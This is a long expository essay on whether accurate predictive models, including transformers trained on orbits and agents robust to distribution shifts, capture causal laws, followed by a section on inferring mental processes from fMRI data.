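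Experiments, in turn, don't settle what would have happened. Suppose a patient in the drug trial took the drug and improved. The trial establishes that 70 per cent of patients improve with the drug and 20 per cent without it, but not whether she would have improved without it. Perhaps everyone who improves without the drug would also improve with it, in which case 20/70, or about 29 per cent, of the treated patients who improved didn't need it. The trial's results would be the same if the drug instead prevented all of those people from improving, but then every treated patient who improved would have needed it.

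*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about interventions is missing from observational data. For a family of simple models with n yes-or-no variables, even someone with infinite observational data can need additional information to describe exactly what every intervention would do. The amount needed grows in proportion to n², so doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples it.

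Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that larger datasets are not enough to turn predictors into explanations, because of confounding. For example, students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, presumably because able students finish quickly. Data on a million more students would make the estimate of this correlation more precise, but would not show whether struggling students should work less.

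The theorem is the best support for the impossibility claim, and Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers beyond the reach of "associational learning systems". But Bareinboim and colleagues warn that their theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, because it concerns what data can establish without assumptions about the model that generated them. Pearl himself says the tools of causal modelling have accomplished all seven tasks. The theorem also implies only that some causal questions stay open, so a particular one may still be answerable.

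### What added assumptions buy

An assumption helps by shrinking the set of models that could have produced the data. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes how researchers justify an assumption, either by appealing to background knowledge or by arguing that it excludes only a negligible part of the possibilities.

The best-known method for inferring causes from correlations looks for colliders, which are variables that two others both cause. Suppose half the patients in a trial take a drug and half have an infection, the two are independent, and either one causes fatigue. Among tired patients, the drug and the infection are correlated, because half of those on the drug are infected, while all of those off the drug must be. A common cause produces the opposite pattern. If the drug causes both side effects and improvement, the two are correlated across the whole trial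 but not among patients on the drug or among patients off it. Because the patterns differ, a program given only recorded data on the drug, the infection and the fatigue can infer that the causal arrows point to fatigue.

It needs two assumptions to do so. One is that no unrecorded variable causes two of the recorded ones. The other is faithfulness, which means that when two variables are independent, the reason is the causal structure and not effects that exactly cancel. The four sorts of patient above violate faithfulness, because the doctors' choice of whom to treat exactly cancels the benefit of the treatment. Exact cancellation is negligible in the mathematical sense, but near-cancellation is not, and in a small sample the two look the same.

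Buijsman sets out the full procedure in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*. A program starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent once others are held fixed. It puts in the arrows at the colliders and works out which further arrows follow. Usually some links end up without a direction. In the drug trial, with the drug now recorded, the program would remove the link between side effects and improvement. It still couldn't determine whether the drug causes both, or whether side effects lead doctors to prescribe the drug, which then causes improvement. Someone who knows that a random draw decided who got the drug can rule out the second possibility, but this knowledge comes from outside the data. With only two variables, tests of independence can never determine the direction of the link between them.

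Other programs, some of them based on neural networks, always return a complete causal diagram, even when part of it has to be a guess. Buijsman describes one that trains a network for each candidate diagram to imitate the data, then trains another network to identify the most realistic imitation. In 100 runs on one dataset, this program found one true arrow 54 times and its reverse 35 times. It also included one false arrow in 95 runs, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that an arrow is real.

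The distribution of random noise can sometimes show which of two variables causes the other. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, trace this idea to a 2006 paper by Shimizu and colleagues on noise that doesn't follow the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. For example, let x be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the noise e be another independent +1 or −1, and let y = x + e. Then y − x is e, which is independent of x, as it should be if x causes y. In the other direction, the best straight-line prediction of x from y is y/2, which is right when y is 2 or −2 but misses by 1 when y is 0. The size of the error depends on y, so x is not a linear function of y plus independent noise. With Gaussian noise, the errors would be independent in both directions and would not reveal which variable is the cause. The method also assumes a linear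 law and no hidden common cause, so it would not have helped with the table of side effects and improvement.

These results refute the strictest form of the impossibility claim. Correlations can reveal the direction of causation without an intervention and without anyone naming a cause in advance. But the inference still depends on the assumptions, and a high accuracy score does not test whether they are true.

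### Invariance across environments

Peters and colleagues instead use evidence about how a relation behaves when conditions change. If a model includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the probability of the outcome given those causes should stay the same wherever the data come from, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. Suppose a second hospital gives the same drug to only 20 per cent of its patients.

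| Improvement rate | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| With side effects | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Without side effects | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| With the drug | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Without the drug | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The method tests every set of predictors and keeps those whose relation to the outcome is the same in both hospitals. Here it keeps "drug" and "drug plus side effects", then reports only the predictor they share, the drug. This doesn't require knowing what differed between the hospitals. The method is also conservative. If the second hospital had differed only in prescribing more painkillers, the overall improvement rate would have stayed at 0.45, so the empty set of predictors would also have passed and the method would have reported no cause. It would also report no cause if the two hospitals were identical.

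Peters and colleagues also applied the method to experiments in which biologists disabled genes in yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the experimental samples than in ordinary ones. After accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two groups of samples, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity. The biologists had disabled neither gene, so this evidence came from disabling other genes.

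### Is causal explanation just invariant prediction?

*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, says that current machine learning and statistics equate causal-mechanistic explanation with invariant prediction. The essay accepts that invariance may be necessary for causality but denies that invariance helps explain mechanisms.

Peters and colleagues guarantee invariance only for the complete set of direct causes, so a single cause can fail the test on its own. Suppose a drug helps 90 per cent of people who carry a certain gene and 50 per cent of everyone else. In a hospital where half the patients are carriers, 70 per cent of treated patients improve. In a hospital where a tenth are carriers, 54 per cent improve. The drug fails the test even though it causes improvement in both hospitals, and it would pass only if the data included the gene. When a relation changes between settings,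 then, the model has left something out or mistaken a correlate for a cause, but the change alone does not show which.

The test is also only as good as the variety of environments in it. If every hospital supplies the drug in blue capsules, the colour of the capsule predicts improvement just as reliably as the drug does. The colour would fail the test only in a hospital that used blue capsules for something else.

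Even the right invariant relation may not reveal the mechanism. For example, the brain might convert one drug for Parkinson's disease into dopamine, while another drug blocks an enzyme that breaks dopamine down. Each could give improvement rates of 0.7 and 0.2 in every hospital. To find out which mechanism is at work, a researcher would have to measure or disable the enzyme. Until then, the invariant relation would explain the improvement by Woodward's standard but not by Craver's.

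### Recorded data can contain interventions

A program can learn correlations from the records of an experiment as well as from passive observation, a distinction often missed in the impossibility claim. In the drug trial, a random draw decided who got the drug, so nothing else influenced both the treatment and the outcome. P(improve | drug) therefore equals P(improve | do(drug)), and a program that only fits the records learns a true causal effect of 0.7 against 0.2.

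Lange and Kording write that answering causal questions requires either expert knowledge or a qualitatively different kind of data, from interventions or from natural events that resemble them. People get such data by acting, and children learn a good deal about causes this way. Lange and Kording also think that researchers worry too much about mathematical guarantees of identifiability, since an agent in a complicated world mostly needs causal models that are good enough to act on.

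Brain recordings provide both causal and correlational evidence. An experimenter who chooses which sounds to play is intervening on the stimulus, so the link from sound to brain response is causal. But the features of a sound may vary together, as letters and speech sounds did in the earlier example. The activity of two brain regions can also be correlated because the same stimulus drives both.

This reply shows that fitting correlations can sometimes yield causal knowledge, but that knowledge isn't easy to recognise. The numbers in the trial's records would look the same if patients had chosen the drug themselves, so the researcher needs to know how the data came about before trusting the model's result.

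### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent able to make good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The result holds however the agent is designed or trained.

The proof treats the agent's decisions as answers to questions. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient will improve, and we tell it that someone has forced side effects to occur. The true improvement rate is then 0.45, so the best bet is "no". An agent that relied on the observed rate of 0.64 would bet "yes" and lose more often than it won. One good bet shows that the agent isn't treating the correlation as a cause.

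To recover the exact rate, we tell the agent that someone will also make the patient improve with probability p. The chance of improvement is now 0.45 + 0.55p, which passes one half when p is 1/11. An agent that always bets well will switch from "no" to "yes" at that point, and anyone who sees the switch can calculate the original rate of 0.45. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to reconstruct the causal diagram, including its probabilities, for everything that affects the agent's success.

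Their theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change the part of the environment that determines its success, as when a program labels a picture.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that no single choice is right everywhere.
- The agent decides well under every mixture of "local" interventions, which alter one variable's value without reference to the others, on every relevant variable.
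- The proof also supposes that the agent knows which change has occurred, like a doctor who moves to a ward whose patients have all had a known treatment. An agent that copes without being told would also satisfy the theorem.

There are also finely tuned exceptions, such as a cause that changes only the spread of an outcome and never its average. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The reconstruction may then miss weak causal links.

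The theorem weakens the impossibility claim less than its title might suggest. Knowing the right decision under every intervention is already knowledge of the middle level. The theorem shows that this knowledge is enough to work out everything else at that level, but not how an agent could get it from observations alone. Richens and Everitt write that an agent can't learn a causal model, and so can't become robust, if its training data don't identify the model. Their result therefore supports both sides. It links causal knowledge to something researchers can test, and it implies that no design will make an agent fully robust if its data and assumptions don't determine the causes.

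Researchers have since relaxed several of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves through a factory and handles its products.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue many goals in one environment instead of one goal in many environments. They show that one can estimate, from such an agent's choices, the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For example, if an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on all goals of up to 101 steps, its choices determine any such probability to within 0.1. An agent whose goals concern only the next step need not have learned any of these probabilities.

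They tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but they still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The agents had learned from records of random actions, which are in effect a randomised experiment, so the test doesn't show that passive observation would have been enough.

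Richens and colleagues also found that pursuing many goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with changed environments. If two features of the environment always appear at the same moment, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. It would need that knowledge only if an outside intervention changed one of them.

Two papers from 2026 examine agents that choose partly at random or can't see everything around them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to both cases, but notes that if every state looks the same to the agent, the best choices may not depend on how the environment works, in which case nobody can infer the environment's workings from those choices. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals,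 whereas Richens and Everitt required it in the worst case. To give the recovered probabilities a causal meaning, he assumes that the agent's choice of an action counts as an intervention. He also proves that even a perfect agent of this kind need not know what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test. The same limit applies when researchers score a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data. Such data contain no change of environment, so a high score doesn't show the robustness that, according to these theorems, implies causal knowledge.

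## Tests on systems whose true law is known

When researchers simulate a system, they choose the law that governs it, so they can check whether an accurate model has found that law. Nobody can make this check on a patch of cortex, because its mechanism is unknown. One accurate model that lacks the law supports the insufficiency claim. The strict impossibility claim is false if any model finds the law by fitting recorded data. A model's failure to find the law is weaker evidence about the impossibility claim, because a different learner might succeed on the same data.

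Planetary orbits are a common test. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This predicts where a planet will be but doesn't explain why its orbit is an ellipse. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force, F = G·m1·m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses, unlike Ptolemy's epicycles, describe the orbits correctly, so the test is whether a learner can get from a correct description to the force that produces the orbits.

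### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded each system as a list of positions at regular intervals and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The network had 109 million parameters, and the lists contained 20 billion tokens, the units it takes as input. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R-squared above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

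They then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a small new dataset, to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. A network that already calculates forces to predict positions should need few examples to do this. To find the law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data. They ran the search on five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m1)), which depends on only one of the masses. The true law depends on both masses and the distance between them, and none of the five formulas contains all three.

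For comparison, they built an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each unknown force from the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's estimates in all five samples, so the examples were sufficient and the search worked. But the oracle had no law of gravity either, only the right variables. The transformer had therefore failed at something more basic than finding the formula, because it had not sorted the orbits by the quantities that determine the force.

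Part of the task looks unfair, because the recorded positions contain almost no information about a planet's own mass, on which the force depends. A heavy planet and a light one follow the same orbit, since the star pulls harder on the heavy one but the heavy one is also harder to move. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including the true force at two moments of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses don't change during an orbit, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, each of which visibly moves the other. The formula from that network, F ∝ m1/e^r, was also wrong.

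The researchers gave three general-purpose language models from mid-2025 a smaller version of the test, along with ten true force values for each solar system. Most results were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might handle it badly for some incidental reason. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It measures a network's inductive bias by how the network fills the gaps in a small dataset. If a network has learned that an outcome depends only on a "state", such as the masses, positions and velocities of the planets, it should fill the gaps with functions of that state.

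In their simplest example, a counter moves along a row of five squares, starting from square 1, and a network learns to predict the next move from the moves so far. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on square 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

1. The researcher decides which state to test for, here the square the counter is on.
2. She labels each square 0 or 1 at random and makes a dataset of 100 lists of moves, each with the label of its final square.
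3. She fine-tunes a copy of the network on this dataset and records the labels it predicts for other lists of moves.
4. She repeats this 100 times, with new random labels and a fresh copy of the network each time.
5. She compares the predictions for pairs of lists. Two lists that end on the same square should get the same label every time, while two that end on different squares should often get different labels.

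The comparison needs both halves, because a network that gave every list the same label would score perfectly on the pairs that share a square. The networks did well on rows of two squares and worse as the rows grew to five. The transformer did worse than the other types of network.

For the orbits, the outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The researchers compared the network's pattern of predictions with an oracle's. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

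Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and capture lines of each other's discs. The networks learned from 20 million games, recorded only as lists of moves. The researchers report in their main text that each network's preferred next move was legal about 90 per cent of the time, but their detailed results give more than 99 per cent. Yet the networks made weak use of the board on new tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer not trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84.

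Despite these scores, the networks had learned something about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformers to judge which player had more discs, the one trained on games was right 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the untrained one. It seems to have learned a coarser version of the board. Two different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, and the trained networks were more likely to confuse such boards than boards that allow different moves. When the researchers had a network reconstruct the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right. One would expect this, because the networks were trained only to predict moves.

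A low score on the probe shows that a network doesn't rely on the state the researcher had in mind, but not what it relies on instead. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify that state in advance. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), which examines models that learn to predict video, warns that a model may have learned the law even if it produces a physically wrong video.

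### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a cause of the transformer's failure in the way it received positions. Vafa's group had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own token. Training starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so at first the lists for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

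The network learned the bins' positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues tested it with linear probing, which finds the weighted sum of each token's numbers that best matches the bin's true position, and got an R-squared of about 0.86. A circular orbit, mapped through these numbers, became four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map can't measure distance accurately, and it needs distance to calculate gravity. More data helps, but in smaller trials with simple waves, doubling the number of bins required slightly more than twice the data for an equally good map.

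The alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves. Vafa's group had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that grow when a network uses its own predictions as input for the next ones. As a result, the predicted planet often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. With a suitable amount of noise, networks given continuous coordinates predicted better than networks given tokens at every dataset size they tried.

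Even this network did not reliably learn Newton's law. Given up to 100 past positions, it represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. It represented the force better than the ellipse when Liu and colleagues restricted it to the last two positions.

| | Last 2 positions | Up to 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
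| R-squared for the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Predictions many steps ahead | less accurate | more accurate |

Giving a network only two past positions encourages it to learn the force, as an example shows. In the simulations, the star's pull has strength 1 at distance 1, and the positions are 0.2 units of time apart. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull moves it 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the centre, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to calculate that 0.04 somehow, but one given 100 can ignore the force and continue the curve.

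The last row of the table matters most for the dispute because the network that best represents the force makes worse long-range predictions than the one that fits an ellipse. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. A researcher who chose between the two networks by held-out accuracy would therefore choose the one that represents Kepler's ellipse over the one that represents Newton's force.

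The difference would matter if something disturbed the planet. Suppose a collision slows a planet on a circular orbit by 18 per cent. By Newton's law, it will swing in to half its original distance from the star. A network that works from the last two positions should predict this as soon as it has two positions from after the collision. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions, most of them from before the collision, would probably make wrong predictions for some time. Woodward's account of explanation requires a model to get the effects of interventions like this collision right.

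Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, draws a more favorable conclusion about the Keplerian network. People can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and he argues that several "world models" can be equally good for a single task. This is a fair reply to anyone who reads Vafa's result as showing that the transformer found no structure. It also implies that we can't tell from accurate prediction on that task which structure a network found.

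The Newtonian result calls for caution for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, whereas in Vafa's simulations the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. When the mass is unknown, a network can't work out how hard the star pulls from two positions and would need at least a third. Second, the evidence for the force comes from linear probing, which shows that the network contains the information but not that it uses the information to predict. Vafa's group instead tested what their network did on new tasks.

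### Newton's law from real orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law from real solar system data, using much stronger assumptions, in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They trained a network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), taken at half-hour intervals from a NASA database. NASA computes these positions by fitting a gravitational model to observations, so the data were cleaner than raw observations.

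To predict a body's acceleration, their network calculates a vector for every pair of bodies from their relative position, adds up the vectors acting on that body and divides the total by a number specific to it. This is Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration, with the pair vectors as forces and the body's number as its mass. The network also makes the vectors between two bodies equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, states that these parts correspond to forces and their addition. The network had to use the data to learn the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance.

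Symbolic regression then tried more than 100 million formulas for the force, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law. The masses in the trained network had an average error of about 9.1 per cent. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to about 1.6 per cent. As well as explaining the orbits, the formula predicted them more accurately than the network it came from.

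The errors in the masses were largest for bodies that barely affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The orbit of such a body would look almost the same whatever its mass, so the data could not determine the mass. The simulated planets posed the same difficulty for Vafa's transformer.

Other researchers have built in fewer assumptions. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a network that learned to represent motion under gravity by combinations of distance and its rate of change, which are suitable variables for the problem. The network used neural ordinary differential equations, which learn how fast the variables change at each moment. This method still assumes that the present state determines what happens next, much as the two-position limit does.

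How an assumption enters the model also matters. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares two systems that use images to predict the motion of simulated objects such as pendulums and springs. One has an extra component that learned mechanics from labelled examples. For a simple pendulum, this component cut the typical error in acceleration from about 34 to 1.8 radians per second squared, even though matched versions of the two systems made identical internal forecasts. A weaker use of physics may not be enough. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that steering a simulator towards a conserved quantity it has learned, such as energy, does not guarantee that its simulated motions conserve energy.

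### When the best predictor has invented features

Recordings of neurons are much less regular than orbits. In Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*, the computational neuroscientist Tatiana Engel describes the assumption that an accurate model works like the system it predicts. Toneva sees the same assumption behind brain scores. Engel and Mikhail Genkin tested this assumption in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (2020).

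Genkin and Engel simulated a neuron whose firing rate depends on a hidden quantity, which moves like a ball rolling through a landscape of hills and valleys under random knocks. If the landscape has one valley, the neuron's activity stays near one level, and if it has two, the activity switches between two levels. They chose a landscape, generated the neuron's electrical pulses from it, and tested whether a model fitted to the pulses alone could recover the landscape.

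During fitting, accuracy on held-out data rose quickly and then levelled off. The fitted landscape kept changing after that, gaining hills and valleys that the true one lacked, with almost no effect on accuracy. The model with the best held-out score matched the true landscape closely for some simulated datasets but had spurious features for others. Held-out data contain noise too, so when many models predict almost equally well, chance can determine which one scores best.

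More data would solve this problem. When Genkin and Engel generated fresh pulses for every step of the fitting, in effect giving the model unlimited data, it reliably recovered the true landscape. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns a different problem, which remains even with infinite data.

They deal with limited data by fitting models to separate samples and comparing landscapes of equal complexity. True features should appear in both samples, while features fitted to noise should differ. In recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where neurons alternate between vigorous and faint firing, the landscape that recurred had two valleys. This is good evidence that the valleys are not an accident of one sample, but it doesn't test whether a ball in a landscape is the right kind of model for these neurons.

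### Could someone have chosen the bias without knowing the law?

These experiments support the insufficiency claim, since very accurate models lacked the true law or had features that the true system lacked. They also count against the impossibility claim, because Lemos's network and Liu's two-position network learned only by reducing their error on recorded positions, without any intervention on the planets. But each succeeded because someone had given it a suitable inductive bias. Lemos and colleagues write that no one can discover a theory without imposing some assumptions. If choosing the right assumptions requires already knowing the law, the method can only confirm known laws.

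Some of the assumptions needed no such knowledge. A researcher could assume that a network should represent nearby points in space similarly, whatever law governs the motion. A researcher can also choose the amount of training noise by trying several amounts and keeping the one that gives the best predictions.

The limit of two positions is harder to defend. Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew that in Newtonian mechanics the last two positions are enough to determine the next. They say that their assumptions need not "know that much about the underlying law". The limit does not specify the law of gravity, but it does build in an important fact about how gravity works. No one would have chosen it on the basis of held-out accuracy, because models given longer histories predicted better.

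A researcher who had never heard of Newton could still have found this limit by shortening the history until the predictions failed. One position is too few because it doesn't show the planet's direction or speed. Two are enough when all the stars have the same mass. Using as little of the past as possible reflects a general preference for simple, local rules, which scientists could apply to a system they don't understand. They would lose some accuracy, and they would still need to recognise the force inside the network. Liu and colleagues admit that probing requires knowing what to look for.

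Lemos's assumptions contain more of the answer. Newton published his laws of motion and his law of gravitation in the same book, so a network that starts with the laws of motion already has much of his theory. But these laws also apply to springs and colliding balls, so a researcher could learn them from experiments on Earth and then use them to find an unknown force in the sky. The assumption would then come from knowledge of other systems rather than of the answer.

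More varied data could also partly replace an assumption. Liu suggests training networks on many kinds of motion, including chaotic systems, where continuing a smooth curve fails but Newton's laws still hold. The Keplerian shortcut would then produce larger errors during training, and a network would predict more accurately by using the force. The comparison of hospitals in the drug example similarly used a change of conditions to separate a cause from a correlate.

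Neuroscientists have no established equivalent of the laws of motion to build into a model of the cortex, and they often don't know which variables it should include. They can still prefer simple rules, compare models across samples and vary the conditions. Even for the solar system, Lemos and colleagues recommend treating the formulas that symbolic regression finds as a shortlist for further experiments.

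## Inferring mental processes from measured brain activity

*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes an experiment that used functional MRI to compare rats suckling their pups with rats on cocaine. The striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain that responds to rewards, was more active during suckling. The researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

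This conclusion depends on a chain of inferences from the scan. The researchers inferred neural activity from blood oxygen, and a mental process, reward, from activity in the striatum. They also assumed that the striatum's function is to process reward, rather than something that often accompanies reward. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right.

### From blood oxygen to neural activity

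The functional MRI signal rises with neural activity only because blood flow normally increases by more than the neurons need. Oxygen use is the product of blood flow, the oxygen content of arterial blood and the fraction of that oxygen the tissue extracts. If flow rises by 10 per cent and the extracted fraction falls by 5 per cent, oxygen use rises by 4.5 per cent (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). The blood leaving the area then contains more oxygen than before, so the signal rises. But if flow stays the same and the extracted fraction rises by 5 per cent, oxygen use rises by 5 per cent, about as much as in the first case, and the signal falls.

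In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured how often the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal and oxygen use change in opposite directions. Volunteers did mental arithmetic, recalled events from their own lives, did a simple control task and rested, and the main analysis covered 40 people. In the same session, the researchers recorded the BOLD signal and took separate scans to estimate blood flow and oxygen extraction. In about 40 per cent of the voxels whose BOLD signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. These "discordant" voxels made up 22 per cent of all grey matter.

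| Comparison | Discordant, where the signal rose | Discordant, where the signal fell |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and control task | 31% | 66% |
| Arithmetic and rest | 36% | 52% |
| Memory and control task | 12% | 54% |
| Replication with 10 people | 40% | 40% |

Unusual blood vessels in some voxels might have caused this, so Epp and colleagues looked at voxels whose signal rose during the memory task and fell during arithmetic. In the memory task, the signal rose by 0.32 per cent, blood flow by 5.9 per cent and oxygen use by 3.5 per cent. During arithmetic, the signal fell by 0.29 per cent and blood flow hardly changed, but oxygen use still rose by 1.7 per cent. Someone who measured only the usual signal would have concluded that activity in these voxels increased during the memory task and decreased during arithmetic.

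A reanalysis of the data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of the discordance to noise in the estimates of oxygen use. It found no statistically significant change in oxygen use across the group in 77.2 per cent of voxels. Noise can reverse the sign of a small change. If oxygen use truly rises by 1 per cent but each estimate is typically off by 2 per cent, about 31 per cent of the estimates will be negative. In comments published with the reanalysis in the journal eLife, one reviewer pointed out that failing to find a significant change doesn't prove that there was none. A second reviewer noted that the reanalysis's different method of calculating oxygen use may have added noise, but also that the original scans may have been inaccurate in voxels with a lot of arterial blood.

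The reanalysis seriously challenges the 40 per cent figure. But noise of this kind should not push the discordant share above one half, and for falling signals the share was above one half in three of the four comparisons. Either some of the reversals are real or the measurements are biased. A rise in the signal is therefore safer evidence than a fall. Oxygen use rose by an average of 3.1 per cent across all the voxels where the signal rose during arithmetic. Epp and colleagues also found nine regions where the signal fell, but oxygen use did not fall significantly in any of them.

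Oxygen use is itself only an indirect sign of neural activity. The Transmitter's *Arousal neurons’ activity explains brain’s blood flow dynamics in mice* describes recordings from almost 19,000 neurons, which showed that two groups of cells account for changes in blood volume. One group fires more when the mouse is aroused, and the other fires less. Their activity predicted blood volume better than the total firing rate did, because increases in one group and decreases in the other can cancel out in the total. The relation was the same across brain regions, which helps in predicting blood volume from neural activity. Inferring neural activity from blood volume is harder, because different patterns of firing can produce similar blood signals, as Technology Networks' *Two Neuron Types Could Explain Brain Imaging Signals* explains. Nobody has yet shown that the same two groups exist in people.

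### From activity to a mental process

Poldrack calls it "reverse inference" when a researcher concludes that a mental process occurred because a certain brain area was active. As a deduction it is invalid. Even if reward always activates the striatum, activity in the striatum doesn't imply reward, because other things may activate it too. It can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

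P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

Suppose an area is active in 80 per cent of tasks that involve some process and in 40 per cent of tasks that don't. A researcher observes activity in the area during a new task, and her prior probability that the task involves the process is 0.5. Out of 100 such tasks, 50 involve the process and 40 of these activate the area, as do 20 of the other 50. The process is therefore present in 40 of the 60 tasks with activity, so her probability should rise to 0.67. If her prior was only 0.2, the process is present in 16 of the 48 tasks with activity, so her probability should rise to 0.33, and she should still think the process is probably absent.

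Poldrack estimated these quantities for Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain that researchers often associate with language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

Broca's area was active in 19 per cent of the language comparisons and 8.5 per cent of the others. The ratio of about 2.3 is conventionally regarded as weak evidence. If the probability that a comparison involved language was 0.5 beforehand, seeing activity in the area raises it to 0.69. Activity in smaller regions was stronger evidence, with a ratio of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. Broca's area as researchers usually define it has the volume of a 28 mm cube. All these figures depend on which experiments scientists chose to run and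 on the label "language", which covers many different processes.

The mental process that scientists associate with a brain region can also depend on which process they studied there first. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, early experiments showed that the anterior cingulate cortex responds when a task creates mental conflict, such as competing responses. Many papers then inferred conflict from activity there. Later work showed that effort activates the same area even when there is no conflict.

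Poldrack recommends combining scans with evidence from behaviour, but his example shows how hard this can be. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas, including whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others. From activity in three regions, they inferred that such "personal" dilemmas engage emotion more than impersonal ones do. People also took longer to call a personal harm appropriate than to call it inappropriate, which suggested that they had to overcome an emotional reaction. But in 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that the pattern came from a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the harm. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* adds that these regions take part in many processes, which makes the scans a weak test of Greene's theory. The theory might still be right, but both kinds of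 evidence support it less well than they first seemed to.

### Choosing between theories of the mind

Imaging can contribute to psychology without reverse inference. Henson (2006) proposes "forward inference", in which researchers use brain scans to test between two theories that predict different patterns of brain activity. This method doesn't require them to know what any region is for.

Henson's example is how people recognise words from a list they studied earlier. Sometimes they remember seeing the word, and sometimes they just know it was there. On a single-process theory, "remember" and "know" are stronger and weaker degrees of one kind of memory. On a dual-process theory, recollection and familiarity are different processes. Henson reports a qualitative difference between the two judgments in two brain regions, both of which were more active for either judgment than for words people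 correctly called new.

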